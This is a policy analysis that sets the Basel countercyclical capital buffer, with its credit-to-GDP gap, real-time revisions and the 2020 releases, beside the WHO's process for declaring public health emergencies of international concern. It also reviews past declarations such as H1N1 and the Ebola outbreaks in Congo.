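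Some of the misses have a clear cause. In the year before the 2007 crisis, Germany's credit ratio was about 11 points below its trend, according to the Basel Committee, because German banks had taken their risks abroad, where a domestic credit gap cannot detect them. The gap also works less well in emerging economies. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis tested it on a larger group of 53 countries and found that it still gave some warning in the emerging ones, but was barely better than chance at horizons beyond three years. They had no more than ten emerging-market crises in their data, so this result is uncertain too.

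A long, steady boom also makes the gap misleading. The trend gradually catches up with the ratio, so the gap shrinks even though people still owe just as much. Officials who look only at the gap could conclude that the danger had passed.

### Revisions to the gap

The most direct criticism of the credit-to-GDP gap is that it is unreliable when officials have to make a decision. Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, compared the US gap as officials would have calculated it at the time with the gap calculated later from the full record. The revisions were about as large as the gap itself.

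Most of the revision came from changes in the estimated trend. Corrections to the credit and GDP figures explained little of it, so better data collection would not solve this. The trend estimate for the latest quarter changes as later data arrive. If credit keeps growing for years, the revised trend is higher, and what looked like excess credit in that quarter now looks normal. If credit collapses, the revised trend is lower, and the same quarter looks more extreme than it did at the time.

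Edge and Meisenzahl examined two dates, the last quarter of 2001 and the second quarter of 2003, when the real-time gap was high enough to justify a buffer but the final gap was not. They estimated that following the real-time gap could have prevented a large volume of lending but would have raised loan rates only modestly. The buffer would have held back the US economy as it recovered from the 2001 recession.

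Drehmann and Tsatsaronis answer that the final gap is the wrong standard, because officials want to know whether a crisis is coming. The one-sided gap predicts crises better than the two-sided gap, which uses later data, except within a year of the crisis, when it would be too late to raise the buffer. Edge and Meisenzahl count revisions as errors because they treat the gap as a measure of excess credit, whereas its defenders treat it as a warning signal and judge it by how well it predicts crises.

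The defenders have the stronger argument on the choice of indicator, but it does not remove the cost of acting on a false signal, which Edge and Meisenzahl set out to estimate. One of Edge and Meisenzahl's two examples is debatable, however, because the 2003 signal came about four years before the 2007 crisis, and a bank supervisor might well call it early rather than wrong.

### The trend filter

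In *Why You Should Never Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter*, James Hamilton, an economist at the University of California, San Diego, objects to the filter itself. He argues, in a summary reprinted in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, that the filter can create cycles that are not in the underlying data, that it treats the end of a series differently from the middle, and that the usual values of the smoothing parameter are far from those a formal statistical model of the problem would produce.

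Hamilton proposes instead predicting the ratio from its own values at least five years earlier and treating the difference between the actual figure and the forecast as the gap. Drehmann and Yetman (2021), in *Which Credit Gap Is Better at Predicting Financial Crises?*, accept his criticisms in principle but reply that no theory defines excess credit, so the only fair comparison is how well each measure predicts crises. They tested several measures on data from 41 economies between 1970 and 2017.

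Hamilton's method performed poorly when estimated separately for each country. During a long boom, such as the American one in the early 2000s, the regression came to predict fast growth, so fast growth no longer registered as unusual. The method did slightly better than the Basel gap when estimated with one set of coefficients for all the countries, but the practical difference was tiny. Over ten years, any of the gaps would have been wrong for about three years, and the best alternative to the Basel gap would have been right for one more quarter than the Basel gap.

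Hamilton and Leff (2020), in *Measuring the Credit Gap*, revisited an earlier version of that test, with results less favorable to the Basel Committee. They found that five-year growth in the credit-to-GDP ratio predicted crises more reliably than the filtered gap. This measure needs no filter and is easy to calculate, so even if its advantage is small, the Committee's method is hard to defend on grounds of simplicity.

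*On Adjusting the One-Sided Hodrick–Prescott Filter* (2026) shows that the one-sided filter weakens the cycles it should extract and leaves in slow movements that the two-sided filter removes. It proposes two small corrections, including a lower smoothing parameter. These would bring the one-sided gap closer to the two-sided gap, but they might not improve crisis warnings, because the two-sided gap was a worse predictor at the horizons that matter for the buffer.

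### The gap in a recession

In 2011, Rafael Repullo and Jesús Saurina raised a different problem, which is that the gap can rise when the economy shrinks and fall when it grows, because GDP is the denominator of the ratio. A buffer that follows the gap could then require more capital in a recession and less in a boom, the opposite of its purpose. They proposed using GDP growth as the guide instead.

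Drehmann and Tsatsaronis found a very weak negative correlation (−0.08) between the gap and GDP growth across 53 countries from 1980 to 2013. The negative result came mostly from periods when the gap was too low to matter or a crisis had already led to a release of the buffer. Without those periods, the correlation was 0.02, not statistically different from zero.

They also reject the premise, arguing that the buffer protects banks from the financial cycle, which is longer than the business cycle, and that many recessions involve no credit crunch. In Drehmann and colleagues' data, credit grew in real terms during more than half of all recessions. On this view, regulators can be right to build a buffer while the economy is weak if credit is still growing dangerously fast.

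This reply holds on average but not in every case. An average correlation near zero can include countries and years in which the gap gives the wrong signal, as in the British figures for 2009. The Basel Committee leaves such cases to judgment, telling authorities not to follow the guide when the ratio has risen purely because GDP fell. One proposed fix, replacing current GDP with a five-year average, gives fewer wrong signals in recessions but somewhat weaker warnings overall.

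### The release of March 2020

Regulators first released the buffer on a large scale during the pandemic. The Basel rules for the buffer had applied in full only since 1 January 2019, after a three-year phase-in described in Regulation Tomorrow's *Basel Committee guiding principles for operationalisation of sectoral countercyclical capital buffers* (2019). By early March 2020, about a dozen countries and territories, nearly all in Europe, had a positive rate in force. They included only five of the Basel Committee's more than two dozen members: France, Hong Kong, Luxembourg, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

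Most of the authorities that had a buffer cut it within weeks.

| Country or territory | Rate in early March 2020 | Rate after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 2.5% | 0% |
| Norway | 2.5% | 1% |
| Hong Kong | 2% | 1% |
| Iceland | 2% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 1% | 0% |
| Denmark | 1% | 0% |
| Ireland | 1% | 0% |

The Bank of England estimated that its cut would support up to £190 billion of lending to businesses. It also followed the Basel advice to say how long the release would last. It expected to keep the rate at zero for at least a year, and because of the notice period, no increase could take effect before March 2022.

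None of these authorities waited for the credit gap to fall. The pandemic was not caused by excessive lending, and the collapse of GDP that spring pushed credit-to-GDP ratios up, so officials who followed the guide mechanically could have raised the buffer during a lockdown.

The long notice period also limited how much authorities could release. In December 2019, the Bank of England decided to raise its rate from 1 to 2 percent, effective December 2020. Germany had announced its first positive rate, 0.25 percent, for July 2020. Both cancelled these increases before they took effect, so the announcements added nothing to the buffers that banks could use.

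Bank lending held up in 2020, but how much the release contributed is hard to determine. Governments guaranteed large amounts of business loans, central banks supplied cheap funding, and supervisors restricted dividends, all in the same few weeks. Most banks' capital ratios ended the year higher than they began it, so few banks needed the released capital to cover losses.

The best evidence that releasing the buffer helps is indirect. Economists at the European Central Bank found that euro-area banks with little capital above their requirements lent less during the pandemic than banks with more, and Federal Reserve economists found a similar pattern in US lending to small businesses. Banks apparently avoid using their buffers even when the rules allow it, perhaps because they fear the limits on dividends or the reaction of investors. If so, lowering the requirement helps more than telling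 banks that they may fall below it. But this research mostly compares banks with different amounts of spare capital, and those banks may also differ in other ways that affect their lending.

### The bias towards inaction

The United States had no countercyclical buffer to release. The Federal Reserve adopted a framework for it in 2016 and has kept the rate at zero since. In March 2019 it voted four to one to leave the rate there, with Governor Lael Brainard dissenting. When the pandemic came, it temporarily loosened a different capital rule and encouraged banks to use their other buffers.

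The data made a US buffer rate of zero defensible. American households had paid down debt after 2008, and the credit gap was negative for years. Supporters also argued that the largest US banks already faced high permanent capital requirements, including the surcharge for global banks. Many other countries that never used the buffer could make the same case, so a rate of zero does not prove that officials were avoiding a difficult decision.

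Canada and China are better tests because their gaps were well above 10 in the mid-2010s, yet both kept the countercyclical rate at zero. Canada later created a separate buffer for its largest banks, which it could adjust more freely and which it cut in March 2020. So its officials were willing to ask for more capital, but not through the Basel procedure. China probably decided not to follow the guide.

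There are good reasons to expect officials to hesitate before raising the buffer. An increase costs banks money within a year, and they will complain about it. The benefit comes only if there is a crisis, possibly under a different government, and even then nobody can point to the damage the buffer helped prevent. Because the evidence is nearly always mixed, officials can defend leaving the rate at zero, but they look alarmist if they raise it and no crisis follows. Drehmann and colleagues thought rules especially attractive because of the political obstacles to building buffers in a boom. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis expected stiff resistance to even a justified increase during a recession.

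The duty to explain departures only partly corrects this. It exposes an authority that ignores a high guide, but the authority only has to write a plausible paragraph, and no court or international body can overrule it. Officials who want to go above the guide must explain themselves too. The Bank of England went above it before the pandemic, when Britain's gap was far below zero. In 2016 it announced an increase to 0.5 percent, cancelled it that summer after the vote to leave the European Union, and announced another in 2017. Its record suggests that discretion can lead to a higher buffer than the formula would, as well as a lower one, if officials want a buffer available to release.

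Regulators can also respond to local booms with a sectoral buffer, which applies to only one kind of loan, such as mortgages. The Basel Committee has guidance for this version. Switzerland introduced a mortgage buffer in 2013, released it in March 2020 and brought it back in 2022. A sectoral buffer may be easier to defend in public because officials can point to house prices instead of an abstract credit-to-GDP gap, but it gives banks some reason to shift their lending to loans it does not cover.

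### A positive rate in normal times

Since the pandemic, more authorities have set the buffer above zero even when risks seem neither low nor high, rather than waiting for a boom. Regulators call this a positive neutral rate. The Bank of England had moved in this direction as early as 2016. Mondo Visione's *Basel Committee Publishes A Range Of Practices Report* (2024) reports the Committee's statement that an increasing number of jurisdictions have introduced such a rate voluntarily.

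| Country | Rate | Reached in |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 1% | January 2023 |
| Sweden | 2% | June 2023 |
| United Kingdom | 2% | July 2023 |
| Netherlands | 2% | May 2024 |
| Ireland | 1.5% | June 2024 |

A positive neutral rate is meant to address weaknesses in the original design. An authority with a rate of zero has to recognize a boom, overcome political resistance and then wait up to a year for the increase to take effect. If it fails at any stage, it has nothing to release. A standing rate removes most of that risk. It also covers shocks that no credit indicator could predict, such as a pandemic or a war. When the pandemic hit in 2020, Sweden could release 2.5 percentage points at once.

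The drawback is a higher requirement in ordinary years. At a neutral rate of 1 percent, Norland would hold €10 billion of extra equity whether or not anything was wrong, which is like having a small false alarm every year. The effect on the economy is uncertain. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis cite median estimates that raising capital requirements by one percentage point lowers GDP by 0.1 to 0.2 percent, but has a positive effect in the long run because banks are safer. Authorities can offset the increase by lowering other requirements, so that the total stays about the same but more of it can be released. The Bank of England planned to do this when it decided on a neutral rate of 2 percent in 2019.

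Critics can fairly question whether the result is still countercyclical, because a rate of 2 percent in normal times leaves little room to build up capital in a boom if the formula tops out at 2.5 percent. An authority can set a higher rate, but foreign regulators do not have to follow it. There is also no formula for the neutral rate. Australia chose 1 percent and the Netherlands 2 percent, neither of which comes from the credit gap. The gap still has a role, since the Basel Committee still included the buffer guidance in its consolidated guidelines in August 2026, but it matters less where the buffer no longer starts at zero.

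Officials can also release a standing buffer when the economy is weak but there is no banking crisis. Hong Kong did this in October 2024, when it cut its rate again, from 1 to 0.5 percent, to help banks lend to smaller businesses. The cut may have been sensible, but it left Hong Kong with half as much to release if a banking crisis followed.

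## How the WHO declares an international health emergency

Under the International Health Regulations, governments use a short questionnaire to decide which outbreaks they must report, and the WHO's Director-General then judges whether an outbreak is a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). The regulations contain no formula like the one that turns the credit-to-GDP gap into a suggested buffer. Like FSOC's 2012 screen, the questionnaire only picks out cases for closer study, but its criteria are words such as "serious" and "unusual" instead of numbers.

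### Which outbreaks a country must report

Under the Regulations, every country must be able to assess urgent reports from its hospitals and local officials within 48 hours. National officials assess these reports using Annex 2, a decision chart. They must notify the WHO of even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio from the wild virus or a new type of human influenza. For other events they ask four questions, which *The When is Less Important than the What*, a 2023 note from the think tank Center for Global Development, sets out plainly. If the answer to at least two is yes, they must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment.

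Officials must always assess Ebola cases using the four questions. In May 2026, the Democratic Republic of Congo declared an outbreak of the Bundibugyo strain, which began in Ituri province. When there were only a few cases, officials could have answered the questions as follows.

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is the public health impact serious? | Yes | Ebola kills a large share of the people it infects |
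| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Yes | The Bundibugyo strain is rare |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Yes | Ituri borders Uganda and South Sudan |
| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Probably | Several governments restricted travel during earlier Ebola epidemics |

Some of these answers are debatable. This was Congo's 17th Ebola outbreak, according to Daily Sabah's *DRC's Ebola crisis deepens as WHO maintains international emergency* (2026), so an official might not call it unexpected. The question about restrictions requires guessing how other governments will respond. But the severity of the disease and the risk of spread already give two yes answers, so Congo had to notify the WHO. By mid-November the outbreak had caused more than 11,300 infections and 5,500 deaths, but officials did not need those figures to complete the questionnaire.

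Annex 2 is harder to apply when a government would rather not report. CGD points out that a report can lead other countries to restrict travel and trade, which discourages openness. A health ministry that wants to protect the tourist season can decide that a borderline outbreak is not "serious". It also controls when the 24-hour deadline starts, because the deadline runs from the ministry's own assessment and not from the first illness.

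### Unofficial reports

Partly for this reason, the WHO doesn't have to wait for the government and can use other sources, such as news articles, doctors and laboratories. When other countries find signs of a risk abroad, such as an infected traveller or a contaminated shipment, they must also tell the WHO, as far as practicable within 24 hours.

The WHO must ask the country concerned to verify such a report before acting on it. The country has 24 hours to reply and provide whatever public health information it has. The WHO then offers to help assess the outbreak. If the country refuses and the risk is large enough, the WHO should share what it knows with other governments. It cannot send investigators without the country's consent.

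The Regulations give governments some reason to report early, because doing so does not immediately expose them to travel bans. The WHO generally keeps a country's notification from other states until the Director-General declares a PHEIC, the WHO confirms international spread, or local control measures are clearly unlikely to work. Neighbouring countries may therefore learn of the danger later than they would like.

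### The committee and the Director-General

A Director-General who thinks that a PHEIC is under way consults the country where the outbreak is. They have 48 hours to agree. If they don't, the Director-General consults the Emergency Committee and then decides, so the country has no veto.

The Emergency Committee is a group of outside experts. The Director-General chooses its members for each event, mostly from a standing list to which every country can add one expert. The members should include at least one person nominated by the affected country. They elect their own chair, but the Director-General sets the agenda and supplies the information. The committee advises on whether the event is a PHEIC, which measures to recommend and when the emergency should end.

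Article 12 of the Regulations lists what the Director-General must consider:

- information from the affected country
- the Annex 2 questionnaire
- the committee's advice
- scientific principles and the available evidence
- the risks to human health, of international spread and of interference with international traffic

The list has no weights, like the ten factors that FSOC must consider, and Article 12 sets no deadline for the decision. Villarreal notes in *Pandemic* (2021) that if the Director-General does not want to convene a committee, nothing further happens, although WHO member states can apply political pressure.

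The Director-General alone makes the final decision, but the committee has great influence. As of late 2025, the Director-General had gone against its advice only once. CGD complained in 2023 that the committee's membership and discussions were not public and that it applied the criteria inconsistently. The Regulations now require the Director-General to publish the committee's composition and views, but the members still deliberate in private. Outsiders can read the conclusion and a summary of the reasons, but they can't tell how close the decision was.

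### The definition, phrase by phrase

The Regulations define a PHEIC as "an extraordinary event" that poses "a public health risk to other States through the international spread of disease" and could "require a coordinated international response". The definition also requires a determination under the Regulations that the event meets both criteria.

An "event" can be an outbreak or something that could cause disease, so the Director-General does not have to wait for people to fall ill. "Disease" covers any illness, whatever its origin, which means that contaminated food exports or a chemical release could qualify.

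The word "extraordinary" has no definition. It presumably excludes familiar problems such as seasonal influenza, even though influenza crosses borders and kills many people every year. But it leaves unclear whether a known disease in its usual region becomes extraordinary if it spreads faster than before or reaches a city.

An outbreak does not become a PHEIC automatically, however bad it is, because the WHO must first determine that it is one. In this respect, the decision is more like an FSOC designation than a G-SIB score.

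"Risk to other States" refers to what may happen, so the Director-General can declare a PHEIC while every case is still in a single country, as Villarreal explains. The risk must come from international spread, so a deadly outbreak on an isolated island might not qualify, even if the islanders badly needed help.

The word "potentially" makes the definition broader still, because the Director-General need only find that a coordinated response might be necessary. Many outbreaks could meet this definition if officials read it literally, so the decision depends largely on whether they think a declaration would be useful. In 2019, an Emergency Committee advised against declaring a PHEIC for Ebola partly because it saw "no added benefit". Villarreal calls that interpretation questionable, since the definition doesn't require a declaration to have any benefit.

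### Why there is no numerical threshold

A numerical threshold would make the decision more predictable, but none suits every disease. Ten cases of a new influenza that passes easily between people could be more alarming than 10,000 cases of cholera. Zika killed comparatively few people but caused severe birth defects, so a threshold based on deaths would have missed the main harm. Villarreal discusses the same problem in defining "pandemic". A more exact definition gives more certainty, but it may exclude an event that follows no known pattern.

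Case counts also arrive late and depend on testing. Suppose a PHEIC required 1,000 confirmed cases. An outbreak that began with ten cases and doubled every week would cross the threshold after nearly seven weeks. If laboratories confirmed only a quarter of the cases, it would cross two weeks later, with about 4,000 people already infected. Alarms would come latest for the countries with the weakest laboratories, and a government that wanted to avoid a declaration could test fewer people.

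In 2017, the World Bank sold pandemic bonds with numerical triggers. The bonds would pay out for Ebola only if at least 20 people had died in a second country, among other conditions. The epidemic of 2018 to 2020 was one of the worst Ebola epidemics on record. It killed 2,299 people in Congo, by Daily Sabah's figures, but only a handful in neighbouring Uganda, so the bonds paid nothing for it.

Because there is no threshold, a government cannot calculate in advance whether its outbreak will become a PHEIC, and a critic cannot easily show that the Director-General decided wrongly. The definition's vague terms also allow political and economic concerns it doesn't mention to influence the decision.

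### What a declaration changes

After declaring a PHEIC, the Director-General must issue temporary recommendations to the affected country, other countries or both. These may concern vaccination, contact tracing, isolation, checks on travellers or refusal of entry. The Director-General must consider whether a less restrictive measure would protect people well enough, because the Regulations also aim to avoid needless disruption of travel and trade.

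Temporary recommendations expire after three months. The Director-General can extend them for up to three months at a time, but not beyond the second World Health Assembly after the declaration. The Assembly, the yearly meeting of the WHO's member states, normally takes place in May, so recommendations for an emergency declared in August could last about 21 months. The limit has been weaker in practice, since the WHO was still renewing its recommendations for polio in 2025, 11 years after declaring that emergency.

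The Ebola epidemic in Congo shows the ordinary cycle of committee meetings, decisions by the Director-General and updated recommendations. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee on the epidemic of Ebola* (2026), published on 28 August, praised Uganda for stopping transmission but expressed grave concern about the epidemic's growth in Congo. Anews' *WHO says Ebola outbreak in DR Congo remains public health emergency* (2026) reports that the committee met again on 18 November and that the Director-General followed its advice to maintain the PHEIC. Nine days later, WHO (2026) published updated recommendations and called for better security and faster research.

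These recommendations are not binding. The WHO cannot fine a government, close an airport or order a company to supply vaccines. The Director-General asked armed groups in Congo to protect health workers but could not make them do so. Daily Sabah reports that medical teams were attacked and that some health workers had apparently gone unpaid since August. The declaration may have brought in extra help, but it could not stop the attacks or get the workers paid.

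A country may also do more than the WHO recommends. If it blocks travellers or goods for more than 24 hours, it must generally tell the WHO why and review the measure within three months. The WHO can ask it to reconsider but cannot overrule it, so a declaration may expose the affected country to travel bans that the WHO opposes.

According to Villarreal, a PHEIC declaration does not by itself create new legal obligations for states. Its clearest legal effects are on the WHO, which must issue recommendations and, since the 2024 amendments, help countries access vaccines, medicines and other health products. For everyone else, the declaration is mainly a signal, but it can have serious consequences if governments or donors have decided to act on it.

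### National laws and money

Few countries seem to have written the PHEIC into law. *A legal mapping of 48 WHO member states' inclusion of public health* (2024), a review in the medical journal *The Lancet*, searched national legislation for references to health emergencies. Only 16 percent of the countries mentioned the PHEIC, while 37.5 percent used the word "pandemic". The review's summary gives the number of countries as 28 in one place, but 37.5 percent is a whole number of countries (18) if the total is 48 and not if it is 28. If 48 is right, about eight countries mentioned the PHEIC.

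Even that figure probably overstates the automatic effect of a declaration, because a law can mention the PHEIC without attaching any power or duty to it. But a health minister with broad emergency powers can respond to a declaration even if the law doesn't mention it. The review therefore shows that the legal connection is weak in the countries it covered, but not how much governments respond in practice. It suggests that writing the term into national law might strengthen the connection.

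A declaration does not trigger any automatic payment under the Regulations. Developing countries wanted the 2024 amendments to create a new fund, but accepted a mechanism that coordinates existing sources of money. Donors, lenders and insurers can make a PHEIC a condition in their own contracts. In May 2025, member states adopted a separate treaty, the WHO Pandemic Agreement. Some of its duties also depend on the Director-General's declarations, but those duties would bind only the countries that join the treaty.

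### How a country can contest or end a declaration

The affected country can object during the 48-hour consultation and then present its views to the Emergency Committee. The Director-General must give the country as much notice of the meeting date and agenda as necessary, but the country cannot ask for a postponement to prepare its case. The process is much faster than an FSOC hearing and gives the country far less time to gather evidence.

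Once a PHEIC is in force, the country can propose ending it and argue for this before the committee. The Director-General decides after consulting both, and must end the PHEIC if the event no longer meets the definition. The PHEIC has no expiry date, but its recommendations lapse after three months unless renewed, and each renewal gives officials a reason to reconsider the PHEIC itself. The Director-General can keep recommendations in place after the PHEIC ends, to prevent the disease from returning or to detect it quickly if it does.

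No court reviews these decisions. A state in a dispute with the WHO about the Regulations can take it to the World Health Assembly, where other governments decide. Two states in a dispute, perhaps over a travel ban, must first negotiate. They can then ask the Director-General to mediate, and can go to binding arbitration only if both have accepted it.

Congo could not make the Director-General defend a decision before a judge, as MetLife could with FSOC. The lack of court review is easier to justify for a PHEIC because it does not impose supervision or capital requirements on anyone. Court review would also take time, and an outbreak that doubles every week would be 16 times as large after a month. But other countries' reactions can do a lot of harm, and the affected state has no reliable way to recover its losses.

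### The pandemic emergency

Until recently, "PHEIC" was the highest alert in the Regulations. When the Director-General called COVID-19 a pandemic on 11 March 2020, no binding treaty defined the word. Two weeks earlier, he had thought it did not fit. Villarreal notes that between the two dates the number of affected countries rose from 38 to 114 and reported deaths from 2,762 to 4,292, but it is unclear which change, if any, was decisive. Many governments cited the pandemic announcement in their own emergency declarations, although the Director-General had already declared a PHEIC in January.

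The WHO's member states responded on 1 June 2024 by adding a new category, the "pandemic emergency", to the Regulations. The change took effect on 19 September 2025. A pandemic emergency is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease. The disease must have spread widely within several countries, overwhelmed their health systems and caused substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing so. The emergency must also require a faster and broader international response that involves whole governments and societies.

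All of these conditions must hold. By November 2026, the Congolese Ebola epidemic was clearly straining local health services. On the facts reported in August, however, it would have been hard to show that the disease had spread widely within several countries, because Uganda had found no new cases since 16 July.

The Director-General uses the same procedure for both levels, and the conditions for the higher level also contain no numbers. The higher level gives the WHO no power to order lockdowns or vaccination. The South Centre (2025), an organization of developing countries, likewise says the amendments give the WHO no new powers. Health Policy Watch's *WHO head US rejection of international rules on health threats* (2025) describes the higher level's purpose as triggering more effective international collaboration.

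### The states that rejected the amendments

Amendments to the Regulations take effect for every country that does not reject them in time. As of November 2025, 11 countries had rejected the 2024 changes.

| Apparent reason | Countries |
|---|---|
| Domestic approval still pending | Austria, Brazil, Canada, Czech Republic, Germany, Netherlands, Philippines |
| Political objections | Argentina, Israel, Italy, United States |

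The countries awaiting domestic approval can withdraw their rejections once they have it. They rejected the amendments partly because an earlier change had cut the period for objections from 18 months to ten, which was too short for some parliaments. Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia had rejected that earlier change, so the 2024 amendments were due to take effect for them in September 2026, a year later than for other countries.

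The United States announced on 18 July 2025 that it rejected the amended Regulations, according to New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025). CGTN's *U.S. rejects amended WHO health regulations* (2025) reports that US officials called the wording "vague and broad" and presented the decision as a defence of American interests. The WHO's head replied that the rejection relied on inaccuracies. Health Policy Watch quotes Lawrence Gostin, a lawyer who helped draft the Regulations, as denying that they affect US sovereignty.

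The wording is vague, as the US officials say, and terms such as "substantial" disruption leave the Director-General wide discretion over when to issue an alert and what to recommend. But governments remain free to ignore the recommendations. The rejection also has limited effect, because every pandemic emergency is also a PHEIC, so the older rules would still apply to a state that had rejected only the amendments.

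### Graded alerts

The amendments added a level above the PHEIC but none below it. Member states rejected a proposed "early action alert" for events that do not qualify as a PHEIC but still call for advice from the WHO. The final text also omits the regional alerts that some countries proposed.

CGD proposes a more thorough change, a scale like those used for hurricanes and earthquakes. It argues that a yes-or-no declaration signals to the public that it should either ignore an outbreak or panic. The scale would account for how a disease spreads, whether people can pass it on without symptoms, and how much scientists still do not know. Each level could trigger a proportionate response, including the release of money, so a country might receive help before its outbreak was serious enough for a PHEIC. The countercyclical buffer uses a similar sliding scale.

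The comparison with hurricanes is less convincing, because forecasters can categorise a storm by its wind speed alone. Experts grading an outbreak must combine several quantities that they may know only roughly, and the result depends on the quality of hospitals and the behaviour of the public. A scale built on objective measurements would also bring back some of the problems with case counts.

More levels also create more thresholds to argue about. Villarreal reports that a WHO review committee advised against multilayered declarations in 2021, and had found that governments were confused about the difference between a PHEIC and a pandemic. A low alert might be easier to declare because it would do less economic harm, but governments might ignore it for the same reason. The case for grading is strongest where each level has a specific consequence, such as a fixed amount of funding, because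 levels without consequences would give the WHO little more influence.

### Africa's separate declaration

Some regional bodies can also declare health emergencies. The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's public health agency, gained the power in 2022 to declare a public health emergency of continental security. It first used this power for mpox on 13 August 2024, a day before the WHO declared a PHEIC for the same disease. The European Union gave itself a similar power in 2022.

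African leaders had good reasons to want an alert that did not depend on the WHO. The agency had responded slowly to Ebola in West Africa in 2014, and wealthy countries had bought up much of the early supply of COVID-19 vaccines. A continental declaration lets African officials call for action when the rest of the world is paying little attention. It may also push the WHO to move faster, although the timing in 2024 does not prove that it did.

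Africa CDC's legal basis for declaring an emergency is less detailed than the WHO's. Its statute requires close consultation with affected countries but doesn't define an emergency or list any criteria. In 2024, a group of 20 advisers wrote a working definition: a significant event that puts other countries at risk and needs immediate action across the continent. They grouped their criteria into nine areas, including severity, transmission, the state of health systems, the supply of medical products and public fear. Since these criteria are not in the statute, another group of advisers could replace them during the next outbreak.

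Two alerts for one outbreak can also confuse governments about whose advice to follow. Experts who reviewed the proposals for regional alerts under the International Health Regulations warned that these could duplicate the PHEIC, which the WHO had already used for outbreaks largely confined to one region. Africa CDC and the WHO's African office reduced this problem for mpox by agreeing on a joint plan and budget in September 2024. But neither had enough money or staff to guarantee a rapid supply of vaccines and treatments by itself.

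## What the WHO's declarations have shown

The WHO's Director-General has declared nine PHEICs since the current Regulations took effect in 2007. Two were still in force at the end of November 2026, one for polio and one for the Ebola epidemic in Congo.

| Event | Declared | Ended | Time from first international notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza (swine flu) | 25 April 2009 | 10 August 2010 | 7 days |
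| Polio | 5 May 2014 | In force | Not applicable |
| Ebola, West Africa | 8 August 2014 | 29 March 2016 | 138 days |
| Zika and related birth defects | 1 February 2016 | 18 November 2016 | 94 days |
| Ebola, eastern Congo | 17 July 2019 | 26 June 2020 | 350 days |
| COVID-19 | 30 January 2020 | 5 May 2023 | 30 days |
| Mpox, worldwide | 23 July 2022 | 11 May 2023 | 77 days |
| Mpox, Africa | 14 August 2024 | 5 September 2025 | 265 days |
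| Ebola, Congo and Uganda | 17 May 2026 | In force | 2 days |

The last column usually counts from the day a government reported the event or the WHO found out on its own. For the 2024 mpox emergency it counts from the WHO's first bulletin on a new pattern of spread, and for the 2026 Ebola epidemic from laboratory confirmation. Because the starting points vary, small differences between events mean little. Countries had reported polio for decades before 2014. Official documents give two dates for the 2026 declaration, one of which, 16 May, comes from the WHO office for Africa.

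The WHO did not declare emergencies fastest for the deadliest outbreaks. Ebola killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa, yet the declaration took 138 days. Hoffman and Silverberg (2018) compared H1N1, Ebola and Zika in *Delays in Global Disease Outbreak Responses* and suggested that the WHO moved faster when Americans were infected. Three outbreaks are too few to establish this, but it is consistent with the timing of the 2014 Ebola declaration, which came after the virus had reached Nigeria by plane and two infected American aid workers had flown home for treatment. The Associated Press reported in 2015 that WHO officials had discussed an emergency two months before the declaration and worried, in internal emails, about angering the affected countries and harming their economies.

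### Swine flu and the charge of overreaction

In April 2009, young adults in Mexico were developing severe pneumonia, and laboratories in the United States had found a new influenza virus. The first Emergency Committee met by teleconference within 48 hours of the decision to convene it, according to *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*. *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009* reports that the Director-General, Margaret Chan, declared a PHEIC the same day.

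Most of the later controversy was about a separate decision, Chan's move on 11 June to phase 6, the highest of the WHO's six pandemic phases. The phases measured how widely a virus had spread and took no account of how ill it made people. Some European governments had signed vaccine contracts that took effect at phase 6, so they now had to buy large quantities of vaccine against an illness that was mild for most patients. France ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated fewer than six million people.

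A June 2010 report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused the WHO of spreading unjustified fear and causing governments to waste public money. The same month, the medical journal BMJ and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that drug companies had paid some of the experts who helped write the WHO's earlier pandemic guidance. The WHO had kept the names of the Emergency Committee's members secret to protect them from outside pressure, so outsiders could not check whether they had similar ties. When it published the names in August 2010, some members turned out to have declared links to industry.

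A committee of outside experts led by Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, reviewed the WHO's conduct and reported in 2011. It found no evidence of malfeasance and noted that no critic had produced direct evidence of commercial influence on the decisions. It also criticized the WHO for its secrecy, its weak handling of conflicts of interest and its lack of a consistent way to describe the pandemic's severity. The review doesn't prove that there was no commercial influence, because the WHO appointed the reviewers and such influence is rarely documented. But the critics had shown only that the WHO's advisers had ties to companies, as is common among influenza specialists, not that these ties had changed anyone's advice.

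Whether the WHO overreacted also depends on how one counts deaths. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500, whereas a later study estimated around 280,000 in the first year. A WHO-sponsored study found a death toll similar to that of seasonal influenza but more years of life lost, because the victims were younger. Given what officials knew in April 2009, the PHEIC was a reasonable precaution. The expensive mistake was tying purchase contracts to a phase that officials had to announce even if the disease was mild.

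### Four meetings about Ebola in eastern Congo

Congo reported an Ebola outbreak in North Kivu province on 1 August 2018. An Emergency Committee advised against a PHEIC three times before recommending one.

| Meeting | Deaths so far | Advice | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 October 2018 | About 140 | No | Not "at this time" |
| 12 April 2019 | About 760 | No | No added benefit |
| 14 June 2019 | About 1,400 | No | Low risk of wider spread, possible economic harm |
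| 17 July 2019 | About 1,700 | Yes | A case in the city of Goma |

Critics objected to both the wording and the result of the refusals. In 13 earlier statements against a declaration, committees had written that an event did not meet the conditions. In October the committee only advised against a declaration for now, and its reason in April was that a declaration would bring no benefit, which is not part of the legal definition.

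The June refusal is the hardest to reconcile with that definition. Infected travellers had just carried the virus into Uganda, but the committee concluded that the outbreak did not meet all the criteria. A month later a patient reached Goma, a Congolese city that has an international airport and borders Rwanda, and the committee recommended a declaration. The risk to other countries had grown, but the committee had given less weight to actual spread into another country than to the prospect of further spread.

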